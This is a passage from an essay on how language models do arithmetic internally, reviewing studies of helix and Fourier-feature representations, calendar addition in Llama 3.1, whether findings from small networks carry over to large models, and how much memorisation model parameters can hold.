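When they ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360, its internal values rose and fell with periods of 2, 5 and 10. For numbers below 100, the values also had a part that grew steadily with the number. The researchers added a period of 100, partly because it was prominent in the data and partly because people write numbers in base ten. Their formula for the model's internal state at the number *a* is

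*h*(*a*) = *C* · [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*)], with *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100,

where *C* is a matrix of weights fitted to the model. The brackets hold nine values, one for the size of the number and two for each period. A point that goes round a circle while moving steadily forward traces a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call this arrangement, with its four circles, a generalised helix.

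Each circle is a Fourier feature, as in the small network, but its period suits decimal numbers. The circle with period 10 encodes the last digit, and the one with period 2 encodes whether the number is even. If a model could add the angles, it would solve 36 + 59 as follows.

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum, less full turns | Numbers at that angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd numbers |
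| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiples of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | numbers ending in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95, 195, 295 and so on |

All four circles repeat after 100, so 95 and 195 have the same position on each. The model needs the straight part of the helix, or something like it, to distinguish them.

Activation patching showed that GPT-J uses the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its internal state at that number with the state that the formula gives for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's logit by 7.21. Copying in the model's real state for the right number raised it by 8.34, so the helix's nine values accounted for most of the effect. The four circles without the straight part raised it by 6.83, while a polynomial with equally many terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted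 to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

They repeated the test on five other tasks. For comparison, they also used the nine directions in which the model's states vary most. Choosing these directions requires no assumption about the shape of the representation.

| Task | Real state | Nine main directions | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
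| Remainder of *a* divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| *a* divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| Solve *x* − *a* = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

The helix does worse than the nine directions on the last three tasks, so the model presumably uses information about the number in those tasks that the helix leaves out. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude the same, and claim only that the helix is the right description for addition.

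They then traced how GPT-J gets from two helices to an answer.

1. The model places *a* and *b* on the helix, each at its own token.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both to the last position.
3. MLP layers 14 to 18 turn them into the helix for *a* + *b*.
4. MLP layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into logits for the answer.

Patching experiments also support this sequence. At some layers, the helix for *a* + *b* was a better substitute for the model's state at the last position than the 27 directions in which that state varies most. The researchers also found that about 1 per cent of GPT-J's neurons were enough to solve 80 per cent of the problems. They described the input to each of these neurons as a sum of waves in *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*. When they replaced the real inputs with these sums, the model kept about 75 per cent of its performance.

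Kantamneni and Tegmark say they don't know how the model does the third step, the addition itself. They suspect it uses the trigonometric identities for the cosine and sine of a sum, but they could not isolate that calculation. They point out that the Pizza method achieves the same thing differently in small networks, and that the circle procedure may be only one of several methods a language model uses at once. The helix for *a* + *b* had less influence on the answer in Llama 3.1 than in the other two models.

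This gap matters to the disagreement between the two teams. A bag of narrow rules could produce the helix for *a* + *b*, just as local rules probably produce the Othello network's internal board. The patching results show that the model computes the sum in this form and uses it, but they don't show how general the computation is.

### Working out the size and the last digit separately

An earlier study, *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024), shows how a model can divide the work of addition between long and short waves. The researchers gave GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer language model, extra training on sums of numbers up to 260, after which it got 99.74 per cent of held-out sums right. Between layers 20 and 30, its best guess was usually wrong but often within 10 of the answer, and later layers corrected it. For 15 + 93, layer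 33 boosted even numbers and layer 45 boosted numbers ending in 8, which left 108 as the answer.

Zhou and colleagues tested this by filtering waves out of the layers' outputs. Accuracy fell to 5.9 per cent without the long waves (those with periods above about 10) and to 27.1 per cent without the short ones. The mistakes were also of the expected kinds. When the researchers removed the long waves from the MLP layers, the model missed by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Removing the short waves from the attention layers made it miss by less than 6.

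The short waves came from pretraining. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same architecture from random weights on only sums, it developed no short waves, reached 94.4 per cent accuracy and often missed by one. A smaller version, GPT-2 small, reached only 54 per cent. But when they gave it the number embeddings from a pretrained model and trained the rest from scratch, it reached 100 per cent in all five runs. Grunewald conceded that addition has to compete with everything else in a language model's training data. In this experiment the other text helped, because the pretrained model had learned a useful way to represent numbers from it.

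Nikankin and colleagues object that these findings come mainly from a model specially trained in addition, and that Fourier features are only part of a more complex mechanism. The first objection has limited force, because Zhou and colleagues found the same features in GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2, which had no such training and saw only four worked examples in the prompt. GPT-J's wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 in 93 per cent of cases, and Phi-2's in 73 per cent. A model that works out the last digit separately from the size of the answer would tend to make such mistakes. Outsiders can't inspect the internals of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but all their mistakes in the same test were of this kind.

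In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a similar division in how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They replaced the model's MLP layers with a stand-in whose units, called features, are easier to interpret, and traced how the features influenced one another. One path estimates the sum, using a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which activates another for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit, using a feature that activates when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and makes answers ending in 5 more likely. Together, the two paths give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

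This method works without a separate step for carrying, because the right last digit and an estimate that is off by less than 5 always determine the sum. It therefore gives the right answer for any pair of numbers whose sum the model can estimate that closely. But the estimate comes from many features that each cover a small region, and the model needs more of them as the numbers get larger. So, unlike column addition, the method doesn't automatically work for numbers of any length.

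The Anthropic researchers call the features that combine two inputs "lookup table" features. For last digits, the model has memorised the same table that children learn. The researchers explain why it needs this intermediate step. A feature of this kind adds up contributions from the two numbers and activates if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose it activates for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. The pairs 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so their combined total is the same, and at least one of them must also exceed the threshold. No single feature can therefore activate for every pair that sums to 5 and for no other pair. Instead, the model can first recognise particular pairs of digits and then group the pairs that have the same sum.

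When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 and kept the tens digit. When they suppressed the 9 in 59, it answered 91, but adding 6 and 6 in the same way would give 92, so the explanation for the 98 may fit partly by luck. The general pattern was clearer. Interfering with either the last-digit path or the size path left the other mostly intact.

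The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts without a plus sign. In a table of astronomical observations, it helped predict the minute at which a measurement would end, given a start at minute 6 and a usual duration of about 39 minutes. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped predict the year, 1995, which is the volume number plus 1959. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The literal version of the lookup-table view can't explain this, because the model applies a stored sum of digits to problems that aren't written as sums. The model uses a lookup table as part of a more general procedure, as in school arithmetic.

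When asked how it got 95, Haiku answered that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but the researchers traced a different one, so a model's own description of its arithmetic is poor evidence of how it adds.

### How narrow rules can form a circle

The two main accounts describe the same models at different levels, and the evidence for one is often evidence for the other. Take ten imaginary neurons, one for each possible last digit of a sum. The neuron for the digit *r* activates only when the sum ends in *r*, and it then adds this pair of numbers to the output:

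(cos(2π*r*/10), sin(2π*r*/10)).

Each neuron on its own is a narrow rule. The neuron for 5, for example, favours 5, 15, 25 and so on, and does nothing for nine tenths of all sums. But the combined output of the ten neurons is the exact position of any sum on the circle with period 10. For a sum of 95, that output is (cos 180°, sin 180°). The ten rules together are therefore a Fourier feature, and all ten would also count as heuristics under Nikankin's test.

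Conversely, a neuron that takes a smooth wave as input can look exactly like a rule about last digits. Suppose the input is cos(2π(*s* − 5)/10), where *s* is the sum, and the neuron activates only when this value is above 0.9. The wave equals 1 when *s* ends in 5 and is at most 0.81 for any other last digit, so the neuron activates only when the sum ends in 5.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found groups of neurons much like this in Llama 3.1. The 28 neurons they identified in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of that layer, also help the model with questions about months, weekdays and hours. Each neuron's activity rises and falls regularly as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Neurons with the same period add their outputs to the circle with that period. Their combined output points to the right answer, even though a single neuron's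 output may not. For 18 + 4, the neurons with period 10 together point to 2, the last digit of 22.

When the researchers switched off all 28 neurons, accuracy on addition fell from 95 to 24 per cent. When they kept these and switched off all the other neurons in the layer, it fell only to 86 per cent. Two of the 28 have period 2 and distinguish odd from even sums. Without those two, the model gave more probability to numbers next to the right answer.

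These experiments also give some evidence about the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not explain. Each MLP neuron in Llama multiplies two weighted sums, so it could directly do the multiplications that the identities require. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons seem to take one number into each factor. In plain addition, though, all 28 mix both numbers in both factors, and Feucht and colleagues don't show that the result follows the identities. GPT-J's neurons don't multiply in this way, so that model must combine the numbers in some other way.

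The reconciliation works best for rules about remainders and last digits, and is more doubtful for rules about ranges. A neuron that responds to a wave with period 100 could respond to results from 150 to 180, but it should then also respond to results from 50 to 80 and from 250 to 280. Nikankin and colleagues describe their example only as a neuron for the range from 150 to 180. If it doesn't respond to the other two ranges, it isn't part of a circle with period 100. The Anthropic researchers also found features for numbers that begin with particular digits, such as 9 or 95, and these don't fit a description in waves. Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons that write to the directions in which the model holds the sum, so their selection favoured neurons in the shared representation. It also covered only one of the 16 layers in Nikankin's circuit.

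Even where the rules form circles, they may not amount to an algorithm. Ten last-digit neurons would be a sound step in an algorithm if they responded to all the sums they should, but if some of them miss some sums, they are a bag of heuristics with gaps. Nikankin and colleagues found such failures, and Kantamneni and Tegmark report that all three of their models did worse when both numbers were large. On sums of numbers below 100, Llama 3.1 comes close to a complete procedure, getting 98 per cent right, while Pythia gets more than a fifth wrong. The narrow-rules version of the lookup-table view is therefore right about many of the parts, but at least for Llama, this does not justify concluding that the parts form no general procedure. The answer is less clear for Pythia, because nobody has shown whether its errors come from missing rules or from carrying out a general procedure inaccurately.

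### Symbols, words and code

A general procedure for addition should work regardless of how the problem is phrased. But Llama 3's success at multiplication depends on the form. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) report in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* that the 8-billion-parameter model solved 75.4 per cent of multiplications written in symbols, 96.9 per cent written as Python code and 65.3 per cent written as word problems. They wanted to know whether the model has a separate circuit for each form.

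Naganna and colleagues ranked the neurons in the later layers by importance for each form and looked for ones that ranked high in all three. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and then declined, so the most important neurons tend to serve every form. Replacing the shared neurons' activity with average values made performance fall quickly, while doing the same to an equal number of random neurons had little effect. For addition and subtraction, keeping only the shared neurons in the later MLP layers preserved nearly all performance, as long as the researchers drew them from the top few hundred neurons per layer.

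They also took calculations that the model got right as code or as a word problem but wrong in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85 per cent in multiplication. They conclude that the model fails because a shared circuit is in the wrong state, not because it uses a different circuit. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than the figures suggest. The successful run had the same two numbers, and these neurons help produce the answer, so copying their activity may simply transfer the finished answer. Copying the activity of the same number of random neurons corrected almost nothing, but this shows only that the answer is in the shared neurons.

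Naganna and colleagues also write that the shared neurons consistently follow the same types of rule in all three forms. By their strictest measure, only 30.6 per cent of these neurons had exactly the same classification in every form, averaged over the four operations, though 53.9 per cent did for addition. A neuron can have several types at once, so even a small change prevents an exact match. On a more forgiving measure, the types overlapped by about three quarters between any two forms. So the three forms largely share the same neurons, but it is less certain that each neuron follows the same rule in all of them.

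Small changes in the prompt can also affect accuracy. Kantamneni and Tegmark added instructions to their prompts because the models did much worse on a bare "*a* + *b* =". In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested bare prompts with numbers up to 100. GPT-J got 55.9 per cent right and Pythia 58.4 per cent, about 20 percentage points or more below the figures with instructions. The weights were the same for both kinds of prompt, so a wrong answer to one prompt doesn't prove that a model lacks a procedure for the sum.

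Mamidanna and colleagues also tested whether models add three numbers in stages, as a person would usually work out 42 + 20 before adding the third number. They prevented Llama 3 from combining information about different numbers during nearly the first half of its layers. They then let the last position read from the others in just two layers, and made it do the rest alone. On problems of the form *A* + *B* + *C* that the full model solves, the restricted model still got 99.5 per cent right. It can't have worked out *A* + *B* at the position of *B* and stored the result for later. The same restrictions did much more harm on some other tasks, such as multiplication, so this result doesn't describe all the model's arithmetic.

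A larger and older model, GPT-NeoX with 20 billion parameters, got at most 12 per cent of three-number problems right. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, followed it through its layers by converting its internal state into a predicted token at each stage. For harder additions of two numbers, the right answer began to appear only around layers 35 to 40 of 44, and became the top prediction in the last layer. In 64 per cent of cases, the attention layers brought only one of the two numbers to the last position in readable form. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the model treats this number as the input to a function and gradually transforms the other into the result. However, their method detects a number only when the model's state translates directly into that number's token, so it might miss the other number if the model held it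 as positions on several circles.

Researchers do not agree on how pretrained language models add. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier work into evidence for algorithms and evidence for heuristics. It puts the helix of Kantamneni and Tegmark in the first group and the Fourier features of Zhou and colleagues in the second, although both studies describe numbers using waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. A year later, Naganna and colleagues still list bags of heuristics, symbolic pattern matching, separate paths for size and exact digits, and geometric representations as alternative explanations. Most of the evidence comes from models that treat a whole number as one token. Models such as Google's Gemma 2 split numbers into single digits, and Kantamneni and Tegmark expect them to need further steps to put the digits together. Nikankin and colleagues also say that analyzing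 such models might lead to different conclusions.

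## How far a result on a small network carries over

Llama 3 and the network that adds modulo 113 both represent numbers as positions on circles. Researchers looked for circles in language models partly because they had already found them in the small network. Whether a small network supports further conclusions about a language model depends on how strong those conclusions are.

### What one example can establish

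The weakest conclusion is that transformers *can* learn algorithms. The circle network establishes this, since a single example is enough. It therefore refutes any argument that transformers must memorise because of how they are built or trained.

A stronger conclusion is that language models *probably* learn algorithms too. This is an argument from analogy, so its strength depends on how similar language models are to small arithmetic networks. They have to be similar in the factors that determine whether a network memorises or finds a rule, as well as in architecture.

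The strongest conclusion is that a particular model uses an algorithm for a particular task, as Llama 3 might for sums below 100. To establish this, researchers have to examine that model while it does that task rather than rely on an analogy with a small network.

Millière and Buckner write that the findings on modular addition "speak against" the view of language models as giant lookup tables. Their reason, that transformers have turned out to be "perfectly capable" of learning general, rule-like algorithms, is only the weakest of these conclusions.

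They are more careful about the network that plays Othello. They would extend that result to language models only if two conditions held. The training text must contain enough information for a model to learn how the relevant part of the world works, and the pressure to predict the next token must be strong enough to make the model learn this instead of relying on shortcuts. They say neither condition is guaranteed in advance, and in 2024 they saw little evidence that most language models met them. They could also have applied these conditions to modular addition, where the small network had nothing to learn except addition and was under strong pressure to learn it.

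### Where the two kinds of training differ

Nanda and colleagues warn that their network does one simple task with a single circuit, while larger models use more and bigger circuits for much harder tasks. The two also differ in other ways, not all of which make an algorithm less likely in a language model.

| | Circle network | Language model | Likely effect on the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
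| Tasks | One | Millions | Favours procedures that serve several tasks |
| Capacity | All available for addition | Shared with everything else | Rare tasks may get only a few crude rules |
| Passes over the data | Thousands | One or a few for most text | Less memorising of single examples |
| Weight decay | Strong | Usually weaker | Less pressure to discard memorised answers |
| Symbols | 113, all seen in training | Numbers of any length, in digits and words | A full table is impossible, but an exact procedure is harder to find |
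| Answers in the data | Always right | Sometimes wrong, and rarely about sums | A weaker signal for any exact rule |

Whether a network memorises before it generalises probably depends most on how many passes it makes over its training data. When Nanda and colleagues trained a network on fresh five-digit sums, its performance on training and test examples improved together. When they limited the data to 700 sums, it grokked, meaning that it memorised the training examples first and generalised later. Similarly, a network they trained to continue repeated sequences formed induction heads without first memorising when it had fresh data, but grokked when it had only 512 examples. The early table-like stage therefore seems to come largely from repeating a small training set. In a language model, that would mainly affect text that recurs often on the web, such as famous quotations and very easy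 sums.

How much of the addition table the training data cover also matters. When Nanda and colleagues raised the modulus from 113 to 401 and trained on 30 per cent of the pairs, the network generalised immediately at all six strengths of weight decay they tried. It still did with 20 per cent, but with 10 per cent it memorised its pairs and never generalised, although it had about 16,000 of them, four times as many as the original network. So the same architecture can either memorise or generalise on the same task, and the number of examples isn't enough to predict which. A language model's training text probably contains most sums of two small numbers and hardly any of the possible sums of two six-digit numbers, so the model may well treat them differently.

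The original experiment used strong weight decay. Each step shrank every weight by 0.1 per cent, so a weight that did nothing to reduce the loss would halve about every 700 steps. Developers of language models commonly use a setting about a tenth as strong, so memorised answers are more likely to survive alongside a rule that makes them unnecessary.

The answers in the two kinds of training data also differ. Nanda's team measured the loss only at the equals sign, so every correction pushed the network toward getting a sum right. A language model is corrected on every token, and very few of those tokens complete a sum. It is also trained to predict wrong answers that appear in the text, such as the 5 when someone jokes that 2 + 2 = 5.

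The effect of having many tasks is the hardest to predict. Other tasks can crowd out a rare one, as in the analysis by Huang's team, or help with it, as pretraining helped GPT-2 with sums. When many tasks use the same procedure, training on each of them also reinforces it.

These differences make the analogy too weak to support a probable conclusion in either direction. Nanda and colleagues found some version of the circle procedure in every small network that they trained with weight decay and that generalised, including networks with two layers and with other moduli. But their formula fitted less well as the conditions changed. It explained 95 per cent of the variance in the original network's logits, 84 to 92 per cent with two layers, and only 71 to 74 per cent in some slightly less accurate networks trained with dropout instead of weight decay. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama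 3 is much deeper than the two-layer networks, with 32 layers.

Nanda and colleagues think it is unclear whether anyone will be able to explain most of a large model's behaviour the way they explained their small network's, or whether explanations that people can understand always exist. But they find it relatively plausible that researchers will recover fragments of large models and understand them by analogy with small ones. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) extends the small-network approach by training the addition network on several artificial "languages" at once. Each language has its own tokens for the numbers, but all share the layers between input and output. The paper acknowledges that such analyses would be impossible with real language data and large models.

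A result on a small network gives researchers a hypothesis that they still have to test in large models. They have now tested one for modular addition.

### Six months after August

Few texts mention modular addition by name, but people use it when they count months, weekdays or hours. Six months after August is February, because 8 + 6 = 14 and the months start again after 12.

Language models also seem to have what they need to do this on a circle. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) describes circular arrangements of the weekdays and the months inside language models, and presents evidence that these circles are the basic units of computation for some problems. If Llama worked like the small network, it would add six months to August by starting at 240° on a circle of twelve months and turning another 180°, which leads to February at 60°. But there was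 already a reason to doubt this, because the older model GPT-2 has the circles too and fails at both weekdays and months.

Feucht and colleagues tested the prediction on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They asked it questions such as "What month is six months after August?" for every starting month and every number of months up to 24, and similar questions about weekdays and hours. When the number added was at most one full cycle, the model answered 82 per cent of the month questions correctly, 92 per cent of the weekday questions and 97 per cent of the hour questions.

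The next table groups the questions by their ordinary sum, before it wraps around to the start of the cycle. For six months after August, that sum is 8 + 6 = 14. The first column covers sums up to 12 for months, 7 for weekdays and 24 for hours, and the other two columns cover the next two cycles.

| | Sum in first cycle | Sum in second cycle | Sum in third cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 68.1% | 30.8% |
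| Weekdays | 95.2% | 87.8% | 25.0% |
| Hours | 100% | 81.1% | 17.8% |

A system that adds months by rotating around a circle should compute four months after November, which wraps past December, as easily as four months after January. The November case is much harder for Llama, so the model must represent the calendar as having a beginning and an end.

To find out what happens inside, Feucht and colleagues used a refined form of activation patching. Llama's internal state at each position is a list of 4,096 numbers. They searched for a few directions in that space, eight in the case of months, that carry one piece of information, such as the starting month. They then replaced only that part of the state:

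new state = *h*₁ + *R*(*R*ᵀ*h*₂ − *R*ᵀ*h*₁),

where *h*₁ is the state for the question the model is answering, *h*₂ is the state for another question, and the columns of *R* are the chosen directions. Everything outside those directions stays as it was. For example, if they copy the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April", the model should answer December. Just before the MLP in layer 18, such swaps had the predicted effect in 93 per cent of test cases. Just after it, the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower, and the researchers could swap the answer instead. So this MLP seems to be where the model combines the two inputs, and plain sums showed much the same pattern.

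Next, they patched between sums and months. When they copied the relevant part of the state from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. It did so about as reliably as it answers ordinary questions about months. In the other direction, they copied the state from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, and the model tended to answer 14. This worked in more than 60 per cent of cases, if we also count answers that were too high by exactly 100, such as 114. (Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't bother to represent the hundreds when it thinks about months, because the sums are always small.)

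The patched state also distinguished 9 from 21, although both stand for September. This is hard to reconcile with a circle of twelve months, where 9 and 21 are the same point. Feucht and colleagues looked for such a circle at the position where the model produces its answer, but could not find it reliably until layers 22 to 25, well after the addition. Llama first computes 8 + 6 = 14 as an ordinary base-ten sum, then converts 14 to February.

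Llama often adds correctly but then fails to convert the sum into the right month. For example, twenty months after October is June, because 10 + 20 = 30, and subtracting two full years (24 months) leaves 6. Llama gets this question wrong, but when the researchers copied its internal state into an addition problem, the answer was 30. This kind of patching produced the correct sum for 63 per cent of the month questions that Llama got wrong.

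### The same neurons for sums, months and hours

The addition takes place largely in the 28 neurons in layer 18 that also add plain numbers. Feucht and colleagues picked out the neurons that matter for each task separately. All 16 that they found for months and all 15 for weekdays were among the 28, as were all but one of those for hours. The next table gives the effect of switching off the 28 neurons, and of keeping only these and switching off the rest of that layer's MLP. It covers questions that add at most one cycle. (The intact model's scores differ a little from those above.)

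| | Intact model | 28 neurons off | Only the 28 on | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |

A table of separate calendar facts would not behave like this. Llama could easily have stored one, since there are only 144 questions that add between one and twelve months to a month. But if it had stored "six months after August is February" separately, switching off neurons that add plain numbers should not have harmed that answer, and the state from "6 + 8 =" should not have produced February. The literal version of the lookup-table view fails here, as does any version in which the model stores its knowledge of months and hours separately.

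The second step, getting from 14 to February, may still use a lookup table. Feucht and colleagues didn't investigate that step. Llama's accuracy drops from 100 per cent to 68 and then to 31 as the sum moves from one year to the next. I would expect this pattern if the model had learned each link separately and learned the common ones best. But a general rule for subtracting twelves could also fail more often on larger numbers, so this is only a guess. If it is right, Llama answers these questions with a general procedure followed by a small, incomplete lookup table.

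The shared procedure doesn't make the model reliable either. Feucht and colleagues also asked it directly for (*a* + *b*) mod *k*, the task the small networks were trained on. It did badly for most values of *k*, including 7, 12 and 24, even when the sums were no larger than those in the calendar questions. Changing the story around the months also lowered its accuracy, from 81 per cent to 51 per cent when the question was about the month of a birthday, and to 19 per cent when it was about when a pregnant woman would give birth.

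The account is weakest for weekdays, which have no agreed numbering. When Feucht and colleagues copied states from weekday questions into sums, the results came out four too high, as if Monday were 5 rather than 1. When they instead set the positions on the model's decimal circles directly, the results were best with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. They say they don't understand how the model numbers the days. In the second experiment, they also had to exaggerate the positions tenfold, and the method largely failed on some questions, including three months after January. All these results come from one model and from questions that only count forwards.

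### What the small networks got right

The results on small networks pointed to the wrong algorithm for how Llama adds months. In hindsight, the number of tasks probably explains why. A network trained only on addition modulo 113 never needs to compute a sum such as 130, only its remainder, 17. Llama's training data included ordinary sums, prices, dates and page numbers throughout, so the model presumably had a way of adding in base ten that it could reuse for months instead of learning a separate method based on a circle of twelve.

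But the prediction was partly right, because the small networks were a good guide to the parts a language model would use, though a poor guide to how it would combine them. Chughtai and colleagues remark that Fourier transforms are "elegant, but specific to the modular addition task". Llama's use of Fourier features for ordinary addition fits this remark, because finding the last digit of a sum is addition modulo 10, and each of Llama's circles does a piece of modular addition like this.

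The experiment also gives a reason not to infer a computation from the shape of a representation. Llama does represent the months in a circle, both when it reads the question and when it gives the answer, but it doesn't use the circle to add. The shape may also be less circular than it looks. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) reports that, in three models, the output is more sensitive to small changes in the representation at points between two weekdays than at the weekdays themselves. This would make sense if the days were seven separate points that happen to lie in a ring, rather than positions on a continuous circle.

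### When a finding in one model holds for another

Psychologists study a sample of people and ask which population it represents. Trott (2025) argues in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that interpretability researchers face the same question about language models but have no agreed way to answer it. Trott defines a model by its architecture, starting parameters and training data, and the circle network and Llama differ in all three.

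It is also unclear what would count as finding the "same" mechanism in two models. Trott suggests comparing five things: what the components do, where in the model they are, when in training they form, how they interact with other components, and what geometric form they take. The small network and Llama both use circles to add, but the circles have different periods, and Llama has a conversion step after the addition that the small network doesn't need. Whether the mechanism carried over can therefore depend on which features are compared.

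Trott tried out the scheme on a much easier case, attention heads that look at the token just before the current one. For a sentence of *n* tokens, each head gets the score

*R* = (1/(*n* − 1)) × Σ *A*(*i*, *i* − 1),

where *A*(*i*, *i* − 1) is the share of its attention that goes from token *i* to the one before it, and the sum runs from the second token to the last. Trott followed this score through the training of Pythia models in four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine different random starts for each size. Heads of this kind appeared after about 1,000 steps in nearly all of them, or roughly 2 billion tokens. In larger models they appeared somewhat earlier and reached higher scores. Their position in the model was much less consistent.

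This is encouraging, but the models were closely related and had trained on the same text, which is why Trott chose them. The scores also measure only which tokens a head attends to, not what it does with the information. Two Pythia models are far more alike than a network that only does addition and a model trained on much of the web.

Trott's more useful suggestion is about which mechanisms are likely to turn up again. Induction heads are a good candidate because they work directly on tokens and because continuing a repeated passage helps predict almost any text. Researchers identified them in a two-layer toy model, then found them in much larger ones. Rotation on a circle of 113 steps helps only a network that has to add modulo 113. By this reasoning, a toy result is more likely to carry over if the same solution would help predict ordinary text. This would have given researchers fair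 reason to expect base-ten addition in Llama and to be less confident about the circle of months.

The philosophers Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, are less cautious than Trott about what the circle network shows. They see it as a case of "principled understanding", in which a network stops relying on memorised facts and learns the principle that connects them. They then argue that comparable circuits exist in real language models, and cite four studies of ordinary addition among their evidence. In one of the four, Nikankin's team concluded that the models have no algorithm for arithmetic. That study supports the claim that language models contain circuits, but it is hard to use as evidence for the further claim that those circuits are general algorithms.

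Elsewhere in the same paper, Beckmann and Queloz are more guarded. They call the Othello network a "fruit fly" experiment, since the board has only 64 squares and players can see the whole state of the game, and they warn against extrapolating too far from it. They conclude that a language model is a "motley mix" of mechanisms, which I find more convincing than either side's slogan. Some of these mechanisms are memorised fragments, some are shallow shortcuts and some are general procedures, and they work in parallel with little central control. Small networks can be mixed as well. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) notes that the study of clocks and pizzas found networks with several algorithms side by side. Beckmann and Queloz therefore ask which mechanisms do a given task in a given model, rather than how to classify language models as a whole.

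Finding an algorithm in the large model itself doesn't always show that it determines the model's output, because other mechanisms may override it. Beckmann and Queloz describe research on syllogisms in which a circuit correctly handled an argument's logical form, but mechanisms that respond to its content could override that circuit. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument concluding that some apples are institutions than an equally valid one concluding that all apples are fruits.

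## How much a model stores, and what depends on it

A language model can answer from a lookup table only if the table fits in its weights. Researchers have estimated how much the weights can hold, so we can compare that capacity with the size of the table a task would need. This shows which tasks a lookup table could handle, and it doesn't require tracing the model's circuits.

### Bits per parameter

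No rule predicts a random sequence, so a model that has learned to reproduce one must have stored it. Morris and colleagues (2026), in *How much can language models memorize?*, trained GPT-style models on such sequences, which leave nothing to generalise from. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, adapt their measure to lists of questions with random answers. If each answer is one of *V* possibilities, and the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the right answer to question *i*, it has stored

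Σᵢ (log₂ *V* + log₂ *p*ᵢ) bits.

With eight possible answers, a model that only guesses gives each a probability of 1/8 and has stored 0 bits. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 1/2 has stored 2 bits, and one that is certain of it has stored 3. A model's capacity is the most it can store, however large the dataset. Morris and colleagues estimate this capacity at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

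Other estimates are lower. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that models store 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, even with each parameter rounded to 8 bits. Song and Ye found 0.785 bits per parameter in small transformers of the kind that learn modular arithmetic. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models trained on each fact 100 times instead of 1,000 stored about half as much.

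Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that poorly chosen training settings made some earlier estimates too low. They searched for the smallest one-layer transformer that could learn a set of random facts perfectly. For 49,920 facts about 16,640 invented entities, it needed 4,617 parameters outside its embedding table. Those facts amount to about 700,000 bits, or roughly 150 bits for each of the 4,617 parameters, far more than one parameter can hold. Most of the information must therefore have been in the embedding table, which made up 99 per cent of the network. When they counted every parameter, they got 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for their larger datasets, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure.

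They also tried facts that follow a rule. If *a* is a sibling of *b*, for example, then *b* is a sibling of *a*, so a network that learns the rule has only half as many facts to store. Smaller networks were enough for these facts, but only after the researchers tuned many training settings, including weight decay. When they tuned only two settings, the networks needed to be as large as for random facts. The same kind of network can therefore store rule-following facts one by one or use the rule, depending on how it is trained.

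### Which tables would fit

These figures allow some rough sums. They are rough because the estimates differ almost fivefold and come from whole models trained on artificial data.

The full table for addition modulo 113 has 12,769 answers, each taking log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits, so it needs about 87,000 bits. The network that adds on five circles has about 227,000 parameters. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about 820,000 bits, or nine such tables. At Song and Ye's much lower figure, it could still hold two. The network therefore had room to store the table, so something else must explain why it found an algorithm, such as the smaller weights that the algorithm needs.

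Song and Ye found some networks for which storage capacity probably did matter. They trained transformers of many sizes on half of all the problems in modular division. For several moduli, including 113, the smallest networks that got nearly everything right had slightly fewer parameters than the estimated number needed to store their training answers. If that estimate is right, these networks must have learned something more compact than a table.

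Somewhat larger networks had enough room for a table and still generalised without first memorising. Song and Ye explain this by speed. When they trained networks on random answers, the time needed to memorise them was about

*t* ≈ 12 × *e*^(11*f*) epochs,
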